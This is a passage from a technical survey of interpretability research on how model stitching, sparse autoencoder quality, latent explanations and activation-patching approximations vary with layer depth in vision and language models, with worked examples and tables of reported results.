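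Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two networks rely on different information. Their receiver recognized grayscale handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The sender was trained only on plain patches of color, one color per class, and they used the same patches to train and test the map. The joined network scored 100% at every layer they tried. The input contained no digits, so the sender could not have passed on any information about shape. The map had assigned each color to a pattern that the receiver classifies as a digit.

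In a second test, Smith and colleagues used no sender. They drew ten random vectors, added noise to make thousands of points around each, and trained a map from these points into the receiver. This also reached full compatibility. In both tests, the map was trained on different data from the receiver, which is not normal practice. But Smith and colleagues got a similar result in a more standard setting, where each image had a digit and a matching background color. A sender that classified by color could be stitched successfully at all layers into a receiver that classified by shape.

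Direct matching doesn't fully solve this problem. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on images in which the color of one added pixel indicated the class, then stitched it into a receiver trained on the unaltered images. Every objective they tried, including direct matching, gave high similarity in the deep layers, even though the sender relied on the pixel and the receiver relied on the image content.

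They propose training the map on unusual images. For each ordinary image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation at the cut is almost the same as for x. The result, x′, may look nothing like x, but the joined network must respond to both in almost the same way. The researchers train the map to imitate the receiver's response to x′ and then test it on ordinary images. If the receiver relies on the same cues as the sender, it also responds similarly to x and x′, and the joined network works. If not, the map learns a response that is wrong for x.

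With this change, similarity between the pixel-based sender and the normal receiver fell to chance, while pairs that differed only in their random starting weights remained much more similar. The method needs a target from the receiver, so it doesn't help when the map learns from the correct labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no independent measure of true similarity exists, so they can check their method only against cases where the answer seems obvious. They tested only image classifiers.

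### Stitching language models

A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so a map can't succeed by sorting inputs into ten clusters. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They used direct matching in both directions at once. With U for the map from small to large and V for the map back, they minimized the sum of four squared errors:

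‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖V(b) − a‖² + ‖V(U(a)) − a‖² + ‖U(V(b)) − b‖²

Here a and b are the two models' activations for the same token. The last two terms encourage the maps to undo each other. The researchers then measured how well the joined models predict the next token:

| Sender and receiver | Relative depths | Receiver's own loss | Joined loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M layer 3 into Pythia-160M layer 4 | 50%, 33% | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
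| Pythia-160M layer 4 into Pythia-70M layer 3 | 33%, 50% | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT-2 Small layer 6 into GPT-2 Medium layer 10 | 50%, 42% | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT-2 Medium layer 10 into GPT-2 Small layer 6 | 42%, 50% | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 20 into Gemma 2 9B layer 33 | 77%, 79% | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B layer 33 into Gemma 2 2B layer 20 | 79%, 77% | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8.3% |

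Loss is logarithmic, so the percentages understate the larger differences. In the upward Gemma stitch, loss rises by 0.92, which means the joined model assigns the correct token on average only about 40% of the probability that Gemma 2 9B assigns it. For the reverse stitch, the figure is about 81%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits the joined one. This fits GPT-2, where the upward stitch has almost exactly the loss of GPT-2 Small alone. It doesn't fully explain Gemma, where the joined model's loss is 3.28, far worse than the smaller model's 2.52. When the researchers sent Gemma 2 2B's activations up to the larger model's space and straight back down, the smaller model's loss rose by less than 1%. So the translated activations still contain what Gemma 2 2B needs, but in a form that the last layers of Gemma 2 9B cannot use well.

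The results don't support reading the table as a depth profile with Gemma as the late-layer case. The deepest pair has the largest increase in one direction and the smallest in the other. The models, their sizes and their layers also change together, and Chen and colleagues trained the Gemma maps on shorter texts than the other maps. Each pair of models contributes only one pair of layers, which the researchers chose partly for high correlation.

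### Moving probes, steering vectors and SAEs between models

The same maps can carry interpretability tools from one model to another, which tests more than the overall loss does. To use a small model's probe on a large model, one maps the large model's activation into the small model's activation space and applies the probe there. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Pythia pair with eight classification datasets. Probes that read the full activation reached about the same average accuracy as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes limited to a few SAE latents transferred less well, particularly on datasets about programming code and language identification, unless the researchers retrained them.

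An SAE transfers by simple algebra. Suppose that the downward map is Px + p and the upward map is Qx + q. In the notation used above for SAEs, translating down, applying the SAE and translating back up amounts to a new SAE for the large model:

E′ = EP, b′ = Ep + b, D′ = QD, c′ = Qc + q

The new SAE is much worse than the original. In the Gemma pair, the share of unexplained variance doubles from 21% to 42%, and delta loss rises from 0.50 to 0.85. In the GPT-2 pair, delta loss goes from 0.08 to 0.96, although GPT-2 has the lowest stitching penalty of the three families in the upward direction. One cause is that the transferred SAE can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has. It is more useful as a starting point for training, where it saved 30% to 50% of the compute needed to reach a high level of explained variance in the larger Pythia model. (What researchers call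 SAE stitching is a different procedure, which swaps latents between dictionaries.)

An average success rate for stitching can hide large differences between concepts. Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language, and transferred them from the 2B to the 9B model. The transferred vector for German produced German 83% of the time, against 85% for a vector computed on the 9B model itself. For Greek the figures were 4% and 87%, and for Swedish 31% and 79%. For French the transferred vector did better, with 69% against 9%. Transfer tended to work better for languages that are common in web text. All these vectors passed through the same map at the same pair of layers, so whether stitching works at a given depth depends on the concept.

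### Sweeps over depth

The most detailed sweep provides little evidence that stitching gets worse in the middle or late layers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together large 24-layer vision transformers at six depths, from layer 2 to layer 22. The models included DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. The main test was to classify satellite photographs into 62 types of site, such as airports and hospitals.

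Task training failed in the early layers. With DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver, the stitched network's accuracy was 25.1% at layer 2, 52.6% at layer 10 and 68.6% at layer 22. Linear probes on the intact networks scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. Mai and colleagues attribute the early failure to optimization, because the training signal has to travel back through 22 frozen layers before it reaches a randomly initialized map.

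Direct matching made the activations at the cut almost identical to the receiver's, but small errors accumulated in the frozen layers, so the final activations still differed, especially after an early cut. Mai and colleagues therefore first trained the map to reproduce the receiver's *final* activations, then trained it on the labels. This raised accuracy from 25.1% to 51.7% at layer 2 and from 68.6% to 71.8% at layer 22.

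The improvement also shows that a failed stitch is weaker evidence of dissimilarity than it might seem. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task training can still provide evidence that two networks differ, but at layer 2 the low score came largely from a poorly trained map. The score also depends on the type of map. Even with the better training, an affine map reached only 26.1% at that layer, while a small nonlinear network reached 51.7%. Such a network can do more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the two networks are similar.

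Accuracy still rises with depth after the repair, but so does that of the controls, in which Mai and colleagues inserted the same trainable map into a single network. The table shows results for SigLIP2 as sender and DINOv2 as receiver, with the improved training throughout:

| Network | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
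| SigLIP2 into itself | 50.5% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 into itself | 41.5% | 59.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

A network is fully compatible with itself at every layer, so growing similarity cannot explain the rise in the last two rows. At layer 6, both controls score below the linear probes on the intact networks, although a map that changed nothing would have matched them. Low accuracy at early layers is therefore at least partly a training problem.

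The margin over the better control is a fairer measure. It is 3.3 points at layer 6, 7.6 at layer 14, 1.0 at layer 18 and 2.3 at layer 22. With 1,612 test images, each accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the margins at layers 18 and 22 may be mostly chance. On photographs of butterflies and moths, the margin for the same pair was 15 points at layer 6 and less than one point at layers 14 and 22. These margins mostly shrink with depth, but they measure how much the networks gain from being combined, so a margin of zero still means the stitch works as well as a network joined to itself.

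Accuracy does decline at later layers when CLIP, another model trained on images and text, is the sender. With SigLIP2 as the receiver, it peaked at 68.9% at layer 14 and fell to 62.9% at layer 22. CLIP joined to itself also peaked at layer 14. When CLIP was the receiver and DINOv2 the sender, accuracy reached about 72% at layers 18 and 22. The decline therefore appears when CLIP supplies the late activations, which may have lost details that matter for satellite images. Mai and colleagues likewise suggest that a weak sender can discard information that the receiver cannot recover, in which case the lower score correctly reflects that loss.

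Better maps can also connect layers at very different depths. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, with ImageNet accuracy close to that of the original models. Hernandez and colleagues mostly failed to stitch in this direction, from early layers to late ones. Traft resized the activations to fit the receiving network and used more complex, nonlinear maps. Those maps may have learned to compute what the skipped layers would have computed, so the result is better evidence that such networks can be built than that their early and late layers are alike.

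In image classifiers, low scores are most common at early cuts, where the map is hard to train, and false signs of similarity are most likely at late cuts. This is nearly the opposite of the hypothesized decline with depth. It is unclear whether language models follow the same pattern, because Chen and colleagues' three pairs do not separate the effect of depth from that of the model.

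## How does feature extraction with sparse autoencoders change with depth?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's activations into parts. In the notation used above, it encodes an activation x as latents f and reconstructs it as x̂ = Df + c, where each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction.

Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, so each point in a depth profile comes from a different dictionary. This matters more for SAEs than for linear probes, because training a linear probe has a single best solution. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. A difference between two layers can therefore come from the model, the SAEs or the score.

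### What the scores measure

The main types of SAE differ in the function σ, which decides which latents are active:

- *ReLU* sets negative values to zero, and training adds a penalty on the total size of the latents.
- *TopK* keeps the K largest values for each activation. BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole batch, so some tokens get more active latents than others.
- *JumpReLU* keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.

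Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. Its training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the price of each one. The same λ would have different effects at different layers, because activations vary so much in size. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations at each layer to a mean squared length of 1 during training.

Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of active latents per token. The simplest measure of fidelity is variance unexplained:

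average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation, so an SAE that always outputs the mean scores 100%. A few extreme activations can dominate both averages. When Noël included the token that marks the start of a text, the explained variance of one Gemma Scope SAE fell from 0.863 to −3.5, far worse than always outputting the mean. Lieberum and colleagues exclude such tokens from training and evaluation.

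Delta loss is how much the language model's loss rises, from its normal value H to H*, when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Researchers usually insert one SAE at a time, so delta loss doesn't measure how errors from several SAEs combine.

Automated explanation scores measure whether the latents make sense to a reader. In SAEBench, a language model describes a latent after seeing text that activates it, then uses the description to predict which new sequences will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. High scores call for caution because Noël cites work in which similar scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

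### Why 97.9% of the loss is less than it seems

Many papers convert delta loss into loss recovered, the normalized score that SAEBench uses. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes it in an equivalent form:

1 − (H* − H) / (H0 − H)

where H0 is the loss when zeros replace the activation. An SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Suppose that the original loss is 2.4, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.6 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/9.6, or 97.9%.

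The score is high mainly because the baseline is so poor. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so a model with a loss of 12.0 has lost nearly everything it learned. Even a crude replacement that raised the loss from 2.4 to 5.0 would recover 73%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) makes the same objection, using GPT-4 as an example. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

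The baseline loss, measured by replacing one layer's activations with zeros, can also differ between layers because the later layers still run. If those layers contain constant terms, they turn the zeros into some other vector, and the result depends on how many layers are left. Tokens left intact, such as the start marker, can also pass information to the rest through attention. The loss would be the same at each depth only if the network had no constant terms and the activations were set to zero at every token.

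Differences in the baseline can even reverse the ranking of two layers. Suppose that the SAE at another layer of the same model raises the loss by 0.15, but replacing the activations there with zeros raises it to 6.4 instead of 12.0. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.15/4.0, or 96.3%, which is lower than the first SAE's score even though this SAE raises the loss less.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes reporting equivalent training compute instead. Researchers first estimate how loss falls as language models of one family get more compute, and then look up how much compute would produce a loss of H*. If loss follows a power law with a floor L and an exponent α, the share of the original compute is

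((H − L) / (H* − L))^(1/α)

With the losses above and a floor of 1.6, an exponent of 0.10 gives 11% and one of 0.15 gives 23%. These values of L and α are invented, but they show how strongly the answer depends on the fitted curve. A commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of brief research notes, accepts the idea but warns that the right curve is usually hard to find. The commenter prefers the plain change in loss, and suspects that SAEs can be useful even when they greatly reduce equivalent compute.

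Converting delta loss to equivalent compute isn't necessary for a depth profile of a single model, because H is the same at every layer and so both measures rank the layers in the same order. The conversion is more useful for judging whether the damage at a given layer is acceptable.

### Fidelity across layers

In 2024, Gemma Scope made systematic comparisons across layers possible by providing sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues' main comparison uses layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, both near the middle. They put the full set of fidelity curves in an appendix.

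At these layers, Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Unexplained variance was roughly the same for all three, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They suggest that this is because later layers get all their information about earlier ones through the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it. The same share of unexplained variance can therefore lead to very different delta losses. This relationship could also vary with depth, so unexplained variance alone can't show whether SAEs get worse in later layers.

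A fair comparison between layers also needs equal sparsity and equal dictionary size. An SAE with 80 active latents per token usually reconstructs better than one with 40, and a researcher who takes one from each of two layers may mistake the difference for an effect of depth. Gemma Scope includes more than 2,000 SAEs, with several sparsity levels for each layer, so researchers can match on sparsity. Matching on size is harder for the largest dictionaries, which exist only at three layers of each model.

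Gemma Scope 2, the successor suite for Gemma 3 models, has a similar gap. The release page for one of these models, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, lists SAEs with many sizes and sparsity levels at four layers, and a smaller selection at every layer. The suite also includes crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for four layers together, and cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct the MLP outputs of the whole model. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, specialized code keeps the computation for training these tools roughly proportional to the number of layers. They may make layers easier to compare, since one dictionary covers them all.

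Properties other than fidelity can also change with depth. Researchers also use SAEs to make a model forget a subject, which SAEBench measures with an unlearning score. Karvonen and colleagues select latents that are active more often on biology texts than on ordinary ones, and set each to a negative value whenever it is active. A good score requires the model to lose accuracy on questions about dangerous biology but keep it on other subjects.

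The main SAEBench suite covers only middle layers, so it does not show how this score changes with depth. An SAE at a late layer could score low even if it had found biology latents, because attention may already have carried the relevant facts from the biology terms to the token where the model answers. Changing the latents at the biology terms would then be too late to affect the answer. A test of whether the latents detect biology texts, without changing them, could show a different trend with depth.

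Some of the benchmark's other scores are also hard to interpret. Noël cites a 2026 study by David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, in which two of SAEBench's eight scores failed three reliability tests. Both scores are meant to measure whether different concepts have separate latents.

### Explanation quality by depth

A reconstruction can be accurate even if nobody can explain the latents behind it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to write the explanations and tested it at several depths. They insert a latent's direction into the residual stream of this explainer, which then describes the latent in words. Training has two stages:

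1. The explainer learns to reproduce existing explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE latents.
2. For new latents, it writes six candidate explanations each. Another language model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers measure how strongly the texts activate the latent. They then train the explainer to prefer candidates that lead to strong activation, and repeat this stage once.

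They evaluate the finished explanations with three scores. Generative accuracy is the share of new texts, written from the explanation, that activate the latent to at least half its known maximum. The Input score is the share of latents that activate more on texts that fit the explanation than on neutral texts. For the Output score, they amplify the latent while the model writes, and do the same with two random latents. A language model then has to pick which of the three texts matches the explanation, so guessing would give 33%.

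On Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues tested layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37, or about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth. All three scores peaked at layer 12 and dipped at layer 20. The Input score then recovered to more than 80% at layers 29 and 37, but the Output score kept falling and was lowest at layer 37.

The dip in the middle could be a weakness of this particular explainer. Results from the study's main comparison, which covers two layers in each of three models, make that unlikely. The table shows the scores for SAEExplainer and for explanations that GPT-5 wrote from activating text:

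| Model and layer | Relative depth | Input score, SAEExplainer | Input score, GPT-5 | Output score, SAEExplainer | Output score, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 77% | 77% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 74% | 84% | 86% | 72% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 47% | 68% | 63% | 76% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 78% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 22% | 83% | 73% | 68% | 62% |
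| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 48% | 51% | 47% | 38% | 40% |

Input scores were lower near the middle in all three models, whichever method produced the explanation. In Gemma 2 27B, Output scores also fell almost to chance. SAEExplainer's first training stage had twice as many latents at layer 10 of this model as at layer 22, which might explain some of its decline. But GPT-5's explanations did not depend on this training and their scores fell too, so the difficulty must come from something the methods share, such as the latents or the scoring procedure.

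The table is weaker evidence that the Output score generally declines in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the score was about the same three quarters of the way through the model as in the middle. Each score comes from 300 latents and has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so most of these small differences could be due to chance. The decline that He and colleagues report is strongest at layer 37, near the end of the model.

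### Why another study finds the best results in late layers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about late layers. Their method, DAFI, writes separate descriptions of what activates a latent, what the latent promotes in the output, and how the two are related. An AI agent tests these descriptions and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

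Their Output score is based on the tokens that become more or less likely when the researchers amplify the latent:

(promoted tokens that fit − suppressed tokens that fit) / all promoted tokens

A language model identifies which tokens fit the description, and each token counts in proportion to the change in its score. The second term penalizes vague descriptions, which would also fit tokens that the latent suppresses.

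Liu and colleagues tested five layers of Gemma 2 2B. They had 50 latents per layer, and used 20 of those to compare DAFI with Token Change, an older method that describes a latent by the tokens it makes more likely:

| Layer | Relative depth | Token Change, 20 latents | DAFI, 20 latents | DAFI before revision, 50 latents | DAFI after revision, 50 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
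| 6 | 23% | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 18 | 69% | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 92% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Layer 24 was best in three of the four columns. In the last column, scores are almost the same across layers, with layer 18 slightly ahead. These similar scores are weak evidence of how hard the latents are to explain at each layer, because the agent stops revising once all three descriptions pass, and an Output score of 0.5 is enough to pass. The extra rounds of revision raise scores most at the weakest layers. The scores before revision are a better guide to difficulty, and they were twice as high at layer 24 as at layer 0.

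The two studies' latest tested layers are at similar depths, 88% and 92% of the way through the model, so depth alone does not explain their different results for late layers. The studies use different models, SAEs and explanations. He et al. use one explanation for both what activates a latent and how it affects the output, and train it on how strongly the latent responds to text. Liu et al. write a separate description of the output after observing the latent's effect on it. Of the 215 latents whose input and output descriptions both passed, 71% had different input and output meanings. One latent at layer 12 responds to tourism but promotes names of destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai. An accurate account of what activates such a latent could easily fail a test of its effects.

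He and colleagues' own results support this explanation. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, they selected explanations for strong activation and varied the number of candidates they chose from. With more candidates, generative accuracy rose and the Output score fell. Training that favors what activates a latent can make an explanation worse at describing what the latent does. This would explain the low score at 90% depth if what activates a latent and what it does differ more often in late layers, but Liu and colleagues don't break down their 71% by layer.

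The two Output scores also measure different effects. Liu and colleagues look at the immediate change in token scores at a place where the latent is already active. Few layers separate a late latent from those scores, so its effect should be direct and easy to name. He and colleagues let the model write a longer text after a neutral opening such as "I think", and ask which text fits. An early latent can influence many later computations, which may give the text a recognizable topic, while a late latent may only make a few words more frequent.

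A researcher could separate these explanations by scoring both kinds of description on both tests, for the same latents. Until someone does this, neither result supports a general statement about late layers. The two studies agree more closely about the middle layers. Layer 12 scored lower than layers 6 and 18 in all four of Liu and colleagues' columns, but these aren't four independent confirmations because the columns share many latents.

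The dip is also absent from the second model that Liu and colleagues tested, the 28-layer Qwen3 1.7B. Its Output scores without guidance from earlier runs were 0.45, 0.18, 0.52, 0.37 and 0.57 at layers 0, 7, 14, 21 and 27. The last layer again scored highest, but the middle layer came second, and layer 7, a quarter of the way through, scored lowest. With 20 latents per layer, these differences may partly be noise.

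Descriptions of the input follow a different pattern across depth, scoring highest at layer 0. In Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's Input score before revision was 0.93 at layer 0 and between 0.79 and 0.82 at the other four layers. Liu and colleagues observe that layer 0 latents often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, which are easy to describe. Their effect on the output is much less obvious, and layer 0 had the lowest Output score before revision.

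### One model, several dictionaries

If a depth profile reflects the model, it should stay similar when researchers use different SAEs. Cho and colleagues tested this with the simplest latents they could find, those that respond to a single word and its variants. Such latents have a clear right answer, and researchers can look for the same word in several SAEs.

They found these latents by comparing each latent's direction with the input vectors of all tokens and keeping the latents for which one token stood out. They then deleted each latent and measured how much the model's score for that token changed, averaged over all positions where the latent was active. As a control, they deleted other latents from the same layer with similar activation strengths.

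Deleting a single-token latent lowered the token's score significantly more than the control did in 178 of 208 layers. The effect also grew with depth. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 on Gemma 2 2B with a set of BatchTopK SAEs, 0.70 on the same model with Gemma Scope, and 0.81 on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope. Noël later re-examined the 0.81 figure and found no reason to dispute it. But Noël found fewer than half as many single-token latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B as Cho and colleagues had reported, despite using their detection procedure, and could not explain the discrepancy.

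Two sets of SAEs on each of two models show how much the profile depends on the dictionary:

| Model | SAEs | Average change in the token's score, first quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers | Layers with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 26 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 9 of 26 |
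| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 18 of 25 |

Damage increases with depth in every row, whichever of these dictionaries is used, but the amount of damage depends on the dictionary. On Gemma 3 1B, the BatchTopK latents cause more damage in the first quarter of the layers than the Gemma Scope latents do in the last. They also have a significant effect in 18 layers, compared with 9 for the Gemma Scope latents. A researcher with only the Gemma Scope results might conclude that single-token latents don't matter in most of this model's layers, when much of the problem lies in the SAEs.

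The measure may also explain part of the shared increase. Deleting a latent with a large activation changes the residual stream more than deleting one with a small activation, and activation sizes differ greatly between layers. The controls account for this within a layer but not between layers. Noël recommends dividing the effect of a deletion by the size of the deletion. Doing so reversed the result of one of Noël's own comparisons, between rarely active latents from two dictionaries.

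Cho and colleagues also found that deleting an early latent caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers after it as deleting a late one. This is partly to be expected, because an early deletion has more later layers to disrupt. Still, the direct effect on a token's score understates the importance of early latents. A latent at layer 3 can be important because later layers use it, even if deleting it barely changes the score for its own token.

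How common single-token latents are at each layer depends on the dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, their share of latents fell from 0.95% at layer 1 to 0.80% at layer 6 with Gemma Scope, but rose from 0.20% to 0.98% with the BatchTopK SAEs. The detection method can select at most 1% of a layer's latents, so it can't measure larger shares.

The cause of these differences is unclear. On matched tokens, deleting BatchTopK latents did more damage than deleting Gemma Scope latents, which use JumpReLU. But in a controlled comparison at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU latents mattered more than TopK latents. The activation function alone can't explain the pattern, so Cho and colleagues point to other parts of the training recipe, such as the data and the size of the dictionary. There is also little theoretical reason to expect two dictionaries to agree. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*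 (2026) proves that if all activations lay along one direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs could reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these could have almost unrelated latents.

Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE learns. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues studied this with SAE stitching, in which they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it contains something the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates existing latents and has to replace them instead. They found both kinds, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete, and the larger one also divided some of the same content differently.

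Comparisons of sparse autoencoders across layers usually keep the dictionary size fixed. If a model represents more features at some layers than at others, 16,000 latents may be nearly enough at one layer and far too few at another. The resulting drop in quality would look like an effect of depth, though a larger dictionary might remove it.

### Choosing a layer for each token

All the SAEs so far assume that a researcher picks a layer first and then analyzes every token there. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, argue that this is a poor fit for how models work, since the layer that matters most may differ from token to token. They train a single SAE on activations from several layers, and choose the layer separately for each token with the score

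s(l) = g(l) · h(l)

Here h(l) is the token's activation at layer l, and g(l) is the gradient of the next token's log probability with respect to that activation. Their product estimates how much the log probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. The SAE reconstructs only the activation at the layer with the highest score.

Zeng and colleagues standardize the scores across layers so that differences in gradient size between depths won't bias the choice of layer. This can't work, because standardizing subtracts the same number from all of a token's scores and divides them all by another, so the highest score stays the highest. If gradients are systematically larger at some depth, the method will still favor it.

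Zeng and colleagues tested ScopeSAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. With 64 active latents, the reconstruction lowered the model's loss by 0.20, and loss recovered was 103%. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10. They believe ScopeSAE improves predictions by removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the next token, and they report interventions that support this.

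The improvement of 0.20 may simply arise because the score used to choose the layer depends on the correct next token. Zeng and colleagues point out that the activation itself comes from an ordinary run of the model and depends only on earlier text. But choosing one of nine layers can still reveal up to 2.2 nats of information about the next token (the natural logarithm of 9), far more than the improvement. Repeating the test with the model's own most likely token in place of the correct one would remove this leak. It would also match practical use, since the correct next token isn't known when a model generates new text.

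## Do circuit methods lose accuracy as they span more layers?

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer, while a circuit can span many layers. A circuit's components can be whole layers, single neurons or attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Every layer between a component and the output is another place where the explanation can go wrong.

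A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a model should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Activation patching, introduced above, copies an activation from the run on one prompt into the run on the other. The effect of the patch is

effect = L(run with patch) − L(run without patch)

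where L is a score for the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda shows how patching effects vary with depth in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the second "John", the only word that differs between the prompts, changes the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, attention heads move the information to the last token, and after that only patching at the last token changes the answer. The small effect at the second "John" in later layers is therefore correct.

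The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying an activation from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, removing one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found many variants of patching in the literature and little consensus on which to use.

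### The gradient approximation

Each patch needs its own run of the model, which makes complete searches expensive. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

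Here a is the component's activation, a′ is its replacement and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. The estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate from a to a′, as if the rest of the model were linear.

Nanda tested attribution patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for the other layers' outputs and for individual heads. The result for the first MLP layer shows that a circuit method can fail early in a model. Nanda suggests that GPT-2 Small uses this layer as an extension of its input vectors. There are only about 50,000 possible input tokens, so moving from one token's vector to another's is a jump between separate points, which a linear approximation may describe badly.

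Another explanation for both failures is that the model rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length before each layer reads it, so the effect of a patch depends on its size relative to the whole stream. In early layers, the stream is the sum of only a few outputs, so each makes up a large share of it.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the error of a linear estimate depends on the size of the patch. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and the model divides it by its length. If a patch adds (0, 0.1), the true result is about (0.995, 0.0995) and the linear estimate is (1, 0.1), an error of 0.005. If a patch replaces the whole stream with (0, 1), the true result is (0, 1) but the linear estimate is (1, 1), an error of 1, because the estimate adds the new direction without removing the old one. The error is 200 times as large as in the first case, though the sideways change is only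 ten times as large.

Nanda proposes holding the length fixed when computing the gradient. In this example, the change gives exactly the right answer for the large patch. Kramár and colleagues analyze the same simplified case and find that the change often makes the answer worse for small patches.

### Important components that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with a large true effect but a small estimated one, which a researcher would wrongly discard. They identified two causes of these underestimates in the Pythia models.

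Gradients can underestimate a patch's effect when attention is saturated. An attention head turns its scores into weights between 0 and 1, and a weight near either end barely responds to small changes in its score. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.998, from a score of 6, and the patch lowers the score to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues correct this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

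A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues compute the gradient repeatedly, blocking a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

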